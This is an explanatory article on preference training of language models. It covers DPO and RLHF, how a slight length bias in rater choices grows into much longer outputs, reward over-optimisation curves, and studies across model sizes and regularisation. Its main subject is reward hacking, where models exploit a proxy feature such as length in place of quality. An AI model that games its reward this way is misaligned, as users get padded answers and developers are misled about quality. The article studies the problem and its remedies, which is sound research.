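# Model size, regularisation and reliance on simple features such as response length

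## Preference training, regularisation and simple features: the background

In preference training, a stage of building a chat model, raters compare pairs of responses and an algorithm adjusts the model towards the kind they chose. The data shows which response each rater chose, but not why. For example, if someone asks how long to boil an egg, one response might give only the time, while another adds a note on altitude and a tip for peeling. A rater may well pick the fuller answer, and be right to. Over many thousands of such choices, longer answers win somewhat more than half of their comparisons, and a model trained on these choices can learn to favour length instead of the quality the raters were judging.

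Preference data usually favours longer responses only slightly. In the comparisons analysed in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses averaged about 956 characters and rejected ones about 940. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) also found only a small preference for longer answers in two standard datasets. Still, length seems to influence people more than other stylistic traits do. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) studied votes on a public site where visitors choose between answers from two models, and found that length mattered more than headings, bold type or lists. A follow-up, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, estimated the weight of length in the votes at 0.2381 and the weight of headings at 0.0290.

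A spurious feature is a property that accompanies the right answer in the training data without making it right. How much a model relies on such features may depend on its size and on regularisation, which is any method that limits how far training can change the model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, proposed that limited capacity, whether from a weak model or from a tight limit on change, makes a model extrapolate more strongly on simple features such as length. The part about regularisation is surprising because engineers often use it to keep unwanted changes small.

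### From choices to a reward

Developers take a model trained to predict text and train it further on prompts paired with good answers. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, produces a model that follows instructions. The model then writes two responses to each of many prompts, and a rater marks the better response of each pair.

To turn these marks into something an algorithm can optimise, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, and that the chance of a rater picking response A over response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

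P(A beats B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

Here x is the prompt, r(x, A) is the score or reward of response A, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which converts the gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, so the raters' choices cannot determine the absolute level of the reward for a prompt.

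In the classical pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers next train a reward model. This is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Its training loss for one pair is

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where y_w is the response that won and y_l the one that lost. The loss falls whenever the reward model puts winners further above losers, whatever property of the text it used to do so. Take a reward model that can detect nothing about an answer except which of the two is longer, and suppose longer answers win 55% of the time. The loss is then lowest when the longer answer scores 0.2 higher, because σ(0.2) is about 0.55.

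The last step trains the language model against this reward. The objective is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

In this expression, π is the model being trained, and π_ref is the reference model, a fixed copy of π from the start of training. E is the average over prompts and the responses π generates. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which can be estimated by averaging log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over responses generated by π, where π(y|x) is the probability that π gives to response y on prompt x. The divergence is zero when the two models give the same probabilities, and it grows as π gives more probability to responses that are unlikely under π_ref.

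β (beta) controls how strongly the objective penalises that departure. A larger beta means a smaller KL budget, so the trained model can move less far from the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the output from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers. The objective is still in use, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis on it.

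In theory, the exact solution to the objective is a model that gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ). A reward gap between two responses therefore multiplies their relative odds by exp(gap/β). With the gap of 0.2 from the example above, the odds shift towards the longer answer by a factor of about 7.4 when β is 0.1 and about 1.5 when β is 0.5. A slight preference in the raters' choices can therefore become a strong one in the model's output, and for a fixed reward, a larger β reduces this effect.

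However, beta has no absolute scale. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing beta by that constant. A beta of 0.1 may therefore impose a stronger restraint in one experiment than in another.

### DPO and the implicit reward

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same theoretical optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues (2023) took the exact solution above and solved it for the reward:

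r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a normalising sum over every possible response to the prompt, which nobody can afford to compute. But it is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

L = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

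Here E denotes the average over pairs in the preference dataset. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with the largest adjustments on pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. The quantity β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) is the *implicit reward*, which has the same role as the reward model's score in RLHF.

If the reference model gives a response a probability of 0.02 and the trained model gives it 0.06, the ratio is 3, its natural logarithm is about 1.10, and with a beta of 0.1 the implicit reward is 0.11. If the probability of a rejected response to the same prompt has fallen from 0.04 to 0.01, its implicit reward is about −0.14. The gap of 0.25 corresponds to a 56% chance that a rater prefers the first response. Real responses run to hundreds of words and have far smaller probabilities, but the calculation uses only the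 ratio for each response.

A larger beta keeps a model trained with DPO closer to the reference model. At a beta of 0.5, the same changes in probability give a gap of 1.24 and a predicted preference of 78%. The model can therefore fit the raters' choices with smaller changes, and the loss then pushes it less to change further.

This restraint is looser than the one in RLHF. DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs and, in its standard form, generates no new responses during training, so it never measures the divergence on the model's own output. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) notes that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not on the way there. When experimenters speak of a KL budget in DPO, they mean a setting of beta, and they have to measure separately how far the model moved from the reference model.

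### Simplicity bias and two kinds of limited capacity

Neither loss favours a good reason for preferring an answer over a bad reason that predicts the choices equally well. Neural networks, however, tend to settle on the easiest feature that predicts the label, which researchers call simplicity bias. For example, an image classifier meant to tell water birds from land birds may instead use the water in the background, and so misclassify a duck on a lawn. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports that when a simple feature and several complex ones all had full predictive power, the networks relied on the simple one alone. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) measure a predictor's simplicity by the number of bits needed to describe it. On their account, a learner minimises the sum of this description length and the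 total bits the predictor wastes across the training examples. With invented numbers, a shortcut that takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.3 bits per example beats a sound rule that takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.1 per example, until the dataset passes 4,500 examples. Simplicity bias can also help, by keeping a network from relying on elaborate cues that hold only in the training environment. Response length is simple in the looser sense that anyone can compute it by counting.

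The term "limited capacity" covers two different situations, so a model with less capacity will not necessarily rely more on simple features.

One reason a model may rely on response length is that it has few parameters. A model with one billion parameters can generally represent less than one with seven billion, and it may have no good internal measure of whether a proof is valid or a summary is faithful. Length may then be among the best predictors it has of the raters' choices.

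The other is having little freedom to move from the starting point, whatever the size of the model. Beta limits this freedom through the model's outputs, while weight penalties limit it by penalising changes to the parameters. An L2 penalty grows with the square of each change and favours small changes everywhere, while an L1 penalty grows with the absolute size and favours changing few parameters.

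Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts how fine-tuning can change a model's weights. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze each original weight matrix W and train a correction BA, the product of a tall thin matrix B and a short wide matrix A. The rank r, which is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, sets how many independent directions the correction can use. A rank-1 correction to a 12,288 by 12,288 matrix, the size Hu and colleagues cite for the language model GPT-3, has 24,576 trainable numbers, compared with about 151 million entries in the full matrix. Raising the rank relaxes the constraint until LoRA roughly matches ordinary full fine-tuning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) treats a lower rank, a weight penalty and a larger beta as forms of regularisation. It also includes more unique training data, because more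 examples leave fewer solutions that fit.

There are good reasons to expect a small model and a strongly regularised large one to behave differently. The large model keeps what it learned before preference training. If it already represents correctness well, a tiny adjustment might be enough to make it favour correct answers, so the constraint would do little harm. A small model under full fine-tuning can change freely to reduce the loss, but it may not have the feature it needs. It is also not obvious whether greater size increases or reduces reliance on simple features. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), a paper on forecasting models, cites work in which larger networks seem to show an additional simplicity bias, despite their greater expressive power.

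The constraints on how training can change a model also differ from one another. A rank-1 update can still be large, a small change in the weights can shift the output considerably, and a KL penalty doesn't directly limit the weights. An experiment that varies one of these constraints tests only that one, so applying its result to the others, or to parameter count, requires further argument.

### Length as a test feature, slope and R²

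Length suits experiments of this kind because a program can count it exactly, without a rater or a second model. Experimenters can also change it without changing the substance. *One Bias After Another* (2026) does this with grade-school mathematics, where an answer can be cut to the bare minimum or padded to several hundred words and stay correct. By the paper's standard, a sound reward model may respond to length in some cases, but padding should not make a wrong answer outscore a right one.

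That standard allows for the fact that length is sometimes part of what makes an answer good. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps may both lengthen the answer and improve it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses two tests on models that grade answers to separate a preference for length from a preference for quality. Only the first test, which pads an answer with filler, distinguishes the two, because a grader that favours quality should not prefer the padded version. The second cuts an answer short, so the longer version is more complete and a grader with either preference would choose it.

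Lamparth and colleagues define a spurious feature more formally, as one that carries no further information about the true reward once the prompt and all the other listed features are known. By this definition, length might not be spurious in a given dataset, because it stands in for qualities such as thoroughness that the list leaves out.

Many studies collect responses, record the length and reward of each without altering the length, and fit a linear regression, which is the straight line that comes closest to the points. The line's *slope* is the average difference in reward associated with one extra token (a word or piece of a word). R² is the share of the variation in reward that the line accounts for. It ranges from 0, where length doesn't help predict reward, to 1, where every point is on the line.

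If three responses have lengths of 100, 200 and 300 tokens and rewards of 1, 2 and 3, the slope of reward against length is 0.01 per token and R² is 1. Multiplying the rewards by ten raises the slope to 0.1 but leaves R² at 1. If the rewards are instead 1, 3 and 2, the slope is 0.005 and R² is 0.25. The steepness of the line therefore doesn't determine how much of the variation in reward is explained by length.

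Both numbers also depend on the set of responses used. Lamparth and colleagues define a model's *linear reliance* on a feature as the feature's coefficient in the best linear fit, which is a slope that takes the other features into account. They stress that the same reward model will in general have a different coefficient on different responses. They also describe removing this kind of reliance as removing an association, which need not be the feature's causal contribution. Causal reliance on length is how much the score would change if only the length changed. A regression on unaltered responses gives some evidence of this, but weaker evidence than a padding test. In their 2024 study, Rafailov and colleagues ran such a regression with the log-ratio inside DPO's implicit reward in place of a reward model's score, and used R² to measure how strongly each model extrapolates on length.

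## How a small length bias in the data grows in the output: DPO on a 2.8-billion-parameter model

Park and colleagues ran a similar regression in March 2024. Their paper came out three months before the comparison of model sizes and shares three authors with it. As far as they knew, theirs was the first study of length in DPO. Researchers already knew that RLHF tends to make models long-winded, and they had an explanation. During reinforcement learning, the language model keeps generating new responses for the reward model to score. Some are unlike anything in the reward model's training data, and if the reward model overrates the long ones, the language model learns to write more of them. DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs and has no separate reward model, so it wasn't obvious that it would also make models long-winded.

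### Answers twice as long

Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, an openly available model, on two public sets of human preferences. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH) contains conversations with an assistant, and Reddit TL;DR contains forum posts with short summaries. After supervised fine-tuning, they ran DPO on all of the model's weights, with a beta of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.5. Each trained model answered 256 held-out prompts, with a limit of 512 tokens per answer.

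The responses raters chose were only slightly longer than those they rejected. In HH, chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In TL;DR, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The standard deviation of length among chosen responses was much larger than these gaps, at 74 tokens in HH (about nineteen times the gap) and 13.9 tokens in TL;DR (about five times).

After standard DPO, the models wrote answers about twice as long on average as those in the data. Smaller betas, which restrain the model less, gave longer answers. In one HH conversation, a user asks whether anyone can drive a U-Haul, a rental removal truck. The fine-tuned model answered "No." After DPO with a beta of 0.1, it wrote more than a hundred words, including remarks on the price of a driver's manual and the amount of plastic packaging in the world. Park and colleagues chose the example to show the benefit of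 their own remedy, so it may not be typical.

They then computed each trained model's implicit reward on two sets of responses and regressed it on the number of tokens. Length had little or no link with the reward on the dataset's own responses, but it accounted for 30 to 46% of the variation in reward on responses the model had generated (a correlation of roughly 0.55 to 0.68). These figures are for models trained with a beta of 0.1, and the other betas gave a similar pattern on both datasets.

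An engineer who tested the implicit reward only on pairs from the dataset would therefore have found almost no length bias. Park and colleagues conclude that the growth in length comes from extrapolation, with the model applying a link between length and reward to responses unlike those it trained on. This is reasonable, but the regression alone can't establish it. They didn't pad or shorten responses to see whether the reward changed, and part of the 30 to 46% may be an artefact of summing the implicit reward over tokens.

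Calling the reward the cause is also somewhat circular. In RLHF, the reward model and the language model are separate, so a fault in one can produce a fault in the other. DPO's implicit reward is calculated from the language model's own probabilities. A higher reward for long responses therefore means that training raised their probability more than it raised that of short ones. This describes the growth in length more precisely but does not independently explain it.

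### Adding a length penalty to DPO

Park and colleagues' remedy starts from the RLHF objective and charges a price α (alpha) for every token:

maximise E[ r(x, y) − α|y| ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response. This is the ordinary objective with r(x, y) − α|y| in place of r(x, y), so the steps that led to standard DPO now give

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x) + α|y|

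In the difference between two rewards Z(x) cancels as before, but the length term remains whenever the two responses differ in length. The *length-regularised DPO loss* is therefore

L = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) + α( |y_w| − |y_l| ) ) ]

The penalty has a plus sign in front of α because the new term accounts for part of the raters' choices, leaving less for the model to learn. When the chosen response is longer, the formula already predicts that raters will prefer it, so the pair changes the model less. Pairs with a shorter chosen response change the model more, because the formula predicts the wrong winner.

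At the start of training both log-ratios are zero, so in standard DPO every pair has a weight of 0.5 in the first update. With an α of 0.01, the weight is 0.45 for a pair whose chosen response is 20 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.55 if it is 20 tokens shorter. With an α of 0.05, the weights are 0.27 and 0.73. Park and colleagues compare the effect to giving each pair its own learning rate.

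With the penalty, answers were only a little longer than the fine-tuned model's. To check whether the penalty affected quality, Park and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with the chosen responses in the dataset. The penalty slightly raised the win rate on HH and slightly lowered it on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant.

The comparison at equal length is more informative, because GPT-4, the judge, tends to favour long answers, which would have put shorter ones at a disadvantage. Raising beta to 0.5 shortens the answers without a length penalty by holding the whole model near its starting point. Models trained with a small beta and a length penalty wrote answers just as short, but their win rates were higher by close to 20% on HH and close to 15% on TL;DR. The targeted penalty therefore avoided most of the loss in quality that came with a high beta. Anyone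 repeating the experiment will first have to work out which settings were used, because the paper gives the values of α for TL;DR as 0.2 and 0.5 in one place and as 0.02 and 0.05 in another, and names two different versions of GPT-4 as the judge.

Length and reward remained linked even when the penalty made answers shorter. The range of 30 to 46% includes models trained with the penalty, and a strong penalty even made the link negative on the dataset's responses. The penalty evidently offset the model's tendency to write more without removing the extrapolation behind it.

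The effects were much weaker in a smaller test on Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, its answers had an average length of 252. Standard DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a GPT model ranked the responses, raised that to 276, and adding the length penalty reduced it to 269. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, were 6.48 without the penalty and 6.50 with it. So DPO doesn't always double the length of answers, even in models of nearly the same size. The two experiments used different models and different data, so we can't tell which of these explains the weaker effects.

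### Length, KL divergence and the course of training

Across all their settings of α and β, Park and colleagues found only a weak relation between average answer length and KL divergence from the reference model. They checked this because smaller betas had increased both, so length might simply have reflected how far a model had moved. Models with a small beta and a length penalty had moved significantly further from the reference model than standard DPO models with a beta of 0.5, yet wrote answers of the same average length.

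A model can therefore move far from its starting point without writing longer answers. Beta limits the total distance, but the DPO loss does not set how much of it comes from changes in length and how much from better answers.

Answers also seem to get longer early in training. On HH with a beta of 0.1, answers from standard DPO were almost twice as long as those of the fine-tuned model within the first 10% of an epoch (one pass through the data). The win rate peaked at about the same point, and further training increased length and KL divergence but not quality. With a length penalty, the win rate improved steadily over two epochs, and the final model beat the standard one with less than 40% of the KL divergence and answers almost half as long.

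Park and colleagues suggest that a model trained with standard DPO quickly learns to write longer answers, gains a few early wins because GPT-4 is itself biased towards long answers, and then fails to learn the more complex features of a good response. This fits findings on simplicity bias, but it is still a hypothesis. It rests on a comparison of two training runs at a single beta, and neither run tracked a more complex feature directly.

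In a later study, published in June 2024, Rafailov and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model on TL;DR with and without the length penalty, over a range of KL budgets. Both versions over-optimised, and their win rates fell past a certain distance from the reference model. The penalty changed the relation between KL divergence and win rate and may have made over-optimisation worse, although the penalised model did better when the comparison controlled for length. So length can't be the only feature that leads DPO models to over-optimise.

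Lamparth and colleagues found that penalising one such feature, length, increased another, expressed confidence. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with about three billion parameters, using reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model, and subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward. The responses became shorter, but the model also got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its score on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without the penalty, reinforcement learning left both confidence and accuracy unchanged.

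Another approach is to adjust the loss for response length. A response's log-ratio is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens, so a long response can accumulate a large implicit reward from small changes at each token. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes dividing this sum by the number of tokens before comparing the two responses. The report's beta of 5 is much larger than Park and colleagues' values, but it isn't directly comparable because it multiplies an average rather than a sum. For a response of 50 tokens, it is equivalent to multiplying the sum by 0.1.

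### Why the DPO loss permits such failures

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of two responses in the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and raters compared only A with B. One trained model gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and a second gives them 0.06, 0.03 and 0.91. A is twice as likely as B in both models, so the two have the same loss if they share a reference model. But the second model outputs C, which no rater judged, 91% of the time.

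Rafailov and colleagues express the general point in linear algebra. A vector v has one entry for every possible combination of prompt and response, and each entry is the log-ratio between the trained and reference models. A preference pair is a vector q of the same length, with +1 at the chosen response, −1 at the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. The product q·v is the gap between the two log-ratios, and the DPO loss depends on the model only through these products.

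Stacking all the pairs gives a matrix Q with one row per pair. Any change u to the model for which Qu = 0 leaves the loss unchanged. The TL;DR dataset has about 92,000 pairs, whereas the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, so there is a vast space of such changes. The probabilities for each prompt must still add up to one, but responses outside the data can gain whatever probability the responses in the data lose.

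To show that this can happen even at the exact minimum of the loss, Rafailov and colleagues use a prompt with three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃. The dataset contains two contradictory judgements: one rater preferred y₁ to y₂ and another preferred y₂ to y₁. Let d be the gap between the implicit rewards of y₁ and y₂. The total loss is

−log σ(d) − log σ(−d)

which is smallest when d = 0. If the reference model gives y₁ and y₂ the same probability, d is zero whenever the trained model also gives them the same probability. The model (0.5, 0.5, 0) therefore minimises the loss, and so does (0, 0, 1), which puts everything on the response that nobody compared. Strictly, a probability of zero makes the log-ratios of y₁ and y₂ undefined, but (0.001, 0.001, 0.998) is a legitimate solution with exactly the same loss as (0.5, 0.5, 0).

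The contradiction is included so that the loss has a minimum. If every rater preferred y₁, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened. Raters also often disagree in practice.

These models would score very differently under the RLHF objective. Suppose the reference model is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The KL divergence from it is about 0.22 for (0.5, 0.5, 0) and about 1.6 for (0.001, 0.001, 0.998), so if all three responses had the same reward, the penalty would count heavily against the second model. A reward model trained on the same two judgements would also have no information about y₃ and might score it far too high. The KL penalty would still apply, but DPO's loss has no such term. Rafailov and colleagues write that the ambiguity in the reward passes directly into the language model.

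Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't fully solve the problem. Lamparth and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, point out that many reward functions fit the same preference data however large the sample is, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one.

### A toy decision tree

Even when a loss has bad minima, training might always end at a harmless solution, because it starts at the reference model and proceeds in small steps. Rafailov and colleagues checked this in a setting small enough to calculate the probability of every possible output.

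The researchers built a decision tree with three branches at each step. A small recurrent neural network chose the branches one at a time, as a language model chooses tokens. They first trained the network to imitate three complete paths through the tree. They then trained it on a single preference between two of those paths, with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They tried betas of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

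All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability onto paths outside the training data, much of it onto just a few paths. The probability of paths in the preference pair fell during training, in some runs by a large amount. DPO sometimes kept a good deal of probability on the preferred path, but repeated runs with the same beta distributed the probability differently. We would expect this if many solutions fit equally well and chance helps to decide between them.

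The experiment is deliberately extreme, with a single preference and a tiny network. It shows that ordinary training can reach the bad solutions, but does not measure how often this happens in large language models.

Rafailov and colleagues also offer a token-by-token account of the role of beta. In a model trained with DPO, each possible next token has an implied value, which includes an estimate of how well the text can continue from there. The estimate combines the values v(t) of all the tokens t that could follow, including tokens that never occur at that point in the training data:

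V = β log Σ π_ref(t) · exp( v(t) / β )

If three continuations are equally likely under the reference model and have values of 1, 0 and 0, their plain average is 0.33. The formula gives 0.57 when β is 0.5 and 0.89 when β is 0.1. If the value of 1 is an error about a continuation that training never covered, a small β passes most of that error back to the tokens before it. This matches Park and colleagues' finding that smaller β values gave longer answers, although the comparison of model sizes found the strongest link between length and reward under smaller KL budgets.

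### Why the failure might follow length

The argument about minima shows that a DPO model can favour responses outside the data, but not that those responses will be long. They could as easily be very short or in the wrong language. The decision tree provides no evidence about length either, because every path through it has the same number of steps.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) summarises a theoretical analysis by Moya and colleagues (2026) of how DPO comes to rely on a spurious feature. When training begins, all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has the same weight, so the first update moves the model along the average difference between chosen and rejected responses. If chosen responses are longer by 3.9 tokens on average, as in HH, part of that update favours length. Even if chosen and rejected responses have the same average length, length can gain some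 weight by correlating with the features that make an answer good. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), a paper on choosing training data that counteracts such reliance, describes Moya and colleagues' result in the same terms.

The small length gap in the data would then push the model towards longer responses, and the looseness of the loss would let it go much further in that direction than the data did. This seems the most plausible reading of Park and colleagues' results, but it doesn't explain why they found little or no preference for length on the dataset's own responses. In the simplified model that Moya and colleagues analyse, the weight on a feature is the same for every response, so a learned preference for length would apply to the dataset's responses too.

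### A case of runaway length

Yamamoto and Kawahara's own experiments show how large the growth can be. They wanted a model to recall facts from documents in its training data. In one test, they used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 265 articles from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Each preference pair had a reference answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. But about two thirds of the model's answers were factually correct and differed from the reference only in style, so standard DPO would have trained the model to avoid many correct answers.

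Their method, style-debiased DPO, reverses the preference in those pairs and gives each about half the weight of an ordinary pair, so that the style preferences in the two groups should cancel at the start of training. The model's own answers were longer than the reference answers in at least 98% of pairs, so the reversed pairs almost always favoured the longer response.

DPO raised accuracy from 56.2% to 59.2% by halfway through the preference data, but over the same period the average answer grew from 28 to 200 words. By the end of training it had reached 382. The median rose only from 140 to 150 words in the second half, so most of the late growth came from a minority of very long answers. By the end, 14% of answers reached the length cap, up from 2.8% at the halfway point. In these answers, the model typically gave its choice near the beginning and then repeated an explanatory sentence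 until it reached the cap, in one case 23 times. Among answers in the required format, those that reached the cap were correct 44.5% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the rest.

Every reference answer ended with the same short template, followed by the special token that ends a response. In a reversed pair, training lowers the probability of the reference answer, including that final token. Yamamoto and Kawahara explain that, with two thirds of the pairs reversed, this made the model less and less likely to stop after giving its answer. In preliminary runs, most answers reached the length cap. Leaving the end token out of the loss reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, and Yamamoto and Kawahara describe what remained as the extrapolation on length that Park and colleagues had reported.

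The comparison with Park and colleagues is limited because here the researchers had deliberately reversed most of the pairs, and those pairs strongly favoured longer answers. The method's effect also varied widely between models. In a second task, about facts that change over time, the average answer grew from 6 to 272 words in Llama-3.1-8B and from 7 to 33 in Qwen3-8B, but stayed at 10 in Gemma4-E2B.

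The original QuALITY pairs nearly always favoured the shorter response. Standard DPO on these pairs cut the average answer from 28 to 15 words at one learning rate. At twice that rate, the average rose to 223 words, with a median of 35, and more than a third of the answers no longer followed the required format. A DPO model's answers can therefore grow much longer even when the data favours short ones.

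## Length and reward in models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters

Park and colleagues ran their length regression on a single model size, so they couldn't tell whether a larger model would rely less on length. In June 2024, Rafailov and colleagues varied both model size and beta. Their paper is mainly about over-optimisation, where further training or a larger KL budget makes a model's output worse. The length regression takes up only half a figure and a few paragraphs.

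### Sixty-three training runs

The researchers fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit TL;DR. They then trained each model for one epoch on the dataset's preference pairs, or about 720 updates at 128 pairs per batch. They repeated this with seven betas and three loss functions, for a total of 63 combinations of model size, beta and loss function.

The three losses depend on the same quantity z, the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and the rejected response:

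DPO: −log σ(z)

IPO: (z − 1)²

SLiC: max(0, 1 − z)

The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap z widens, but more and more slowly. The IPO loss is lowest at a gap of 1 and rises beyond it, while the SLiC loss reaches zero at 1 and stays there. Since z is β times the difference between the two log-ratios, the IPO loss is lowest when that difference is 1/β, which is 10 when β is 0.1 and 2 when β is 0.5.

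The researchers evaluated the final model and four intermediate checkpoints from each run. Each summarised the posts in 256 held-out prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo compared these summaries with the human-written ones in the dataset, with each pair shown in random order. The researchers ran each configuration once and reported no error bars. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring settings mean little.

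### Win rates that rise and then fall

For all three losses, win rates first rose with KL divergence and then fell. Within single runs, models with wide KL budgets reached their best win rate after about a quarter of the data, then got worse as they moved further from the reference model.

This would have been easy to miss in the usual training statistics. Rafailov and colleagues measured how often each implicit reward ranked the chosen response above the rejected one. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had little or no correlation with the win rate. For IPO, the correlation was weakly positive, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

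The 1B model did worst. It moved much further from the reference model than the larger models did at the same betas, and it began to over-optimise almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to over-optimisation, and with IPO it showed little or none. IPO also tended to keep models closer to the reference at a given beta. Its inventors had predicted this, arguing that DPO doesn't enforce the KL constraint effectively because its loss keeps falling.

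Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, examined why the constraint is so loose. Write ρ for the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. At the start of training ρ is zero, and close to that point the DPO loss for one pair is approximately

log 2 − βρ/2 + β²ρ²/8

The middle term favours a wider gap, and the last term penalises a gap that is too wide. If the pairs came from the model in its current state, the last term would pull it back in the same direction as a KL penalty. But the pairs in a fixed dataset come from an earlier model, so the two directions match only while the trained model stays close to that earlier model. Further away, the last term can lower the probability of both responses in a pair, and the lost probability goes to responses outside the data.

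In a toy problem with four possible responses, the two pulls agreed closely at large betas, but at small betas the agreement dropped quickly and sometimes turned negative. Nguyen and colleagues restore the agreement, in theory, by giving more weight to pairs whose responses have become more likely since training began. They report that a capped version of these weights reduced over-optimisation, especially when regularisation was weak. Their analysis may explain why a model that has moved away keeps moving, but not why the smallest model should move furthest.

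### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found in 2023 that a simple formula describes over-optimisation in RLHF, and Rafailov and colleagues fitted it to their own results:

R(d) = d (a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, and a and b are fitted constants. The paper calls them alpha and beta, but this beta is unrelated to the one in the DPO loss. R(0) is zero, so the formula describes a gain over the starting model. Gao's group measured the gain with a fixed reward model that stood in for human judgement, while Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 win rates.

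The gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the derivative, a − b − b log d, is zero. It falls to zero at d = e^(a/b), about 2.7 times that distance. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gain peaks at d = 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20. At d = 12.2, a divergence of about 148, the model is no better than when it started.

The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the square root of the divergence, did about as well as the formula. The results are therefore good evidence for using the square root, but not for the logarithm in particular.

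Rafailov and colleagues found a similar hump-shaped curve when they measured distance by how far the probability of the dataset's chosen responses had fallen. Win rates improved as that probability dropped, up to a point, so it isn't necessarily a bad sign when DPO makes the chosen responses less likely.

An appendix adds results for Google's Gemma 2 2B on the HH conversations, using only DPO and SLiC. The same over-optimisation appeared, so it isn't limited to Pythia or to summaries. The appendix doesn't include a length regression.

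### Setting the KL budget by the amount of data

The curve has a best distance, but an engineer can only find it by training past it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, relate the best KL budget to M, the number of comparisons in the preference data. On their analysis, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min( log M, K )

where K is the KL budget. They model each possible response as having a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A model that may move only K from the reference can gain at most σ√(2K). The data imposes a second limit, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about the others. At best, the model picks the highest reward among those 2M, and the highest of many normal draws increases very slowly with their number. If only a fraction p of responses suits a given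 prompt, the limit is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The budget should therefore grow in line with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes some of the data's information, while a larger one risks over-optimisation. Doubling the data adds only about 0.7 to the budget. Aouad and colleagues tested datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and over that range log M rises from 6.4 to 12.6.

They trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the choices of a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which stood in for human raters. On 128 new prompts, each small model picked the best of N responses, with N up to 8,192, and the large model scored the pick. The peak score followed √log M closely. For the 0.6B model, √log M fitted the peak scores with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. Plain log M reached 0.990, so the test can't distinguish it from √log M at this size. For the two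 larger models, √log M fitted significantly better when the labels had no noise.

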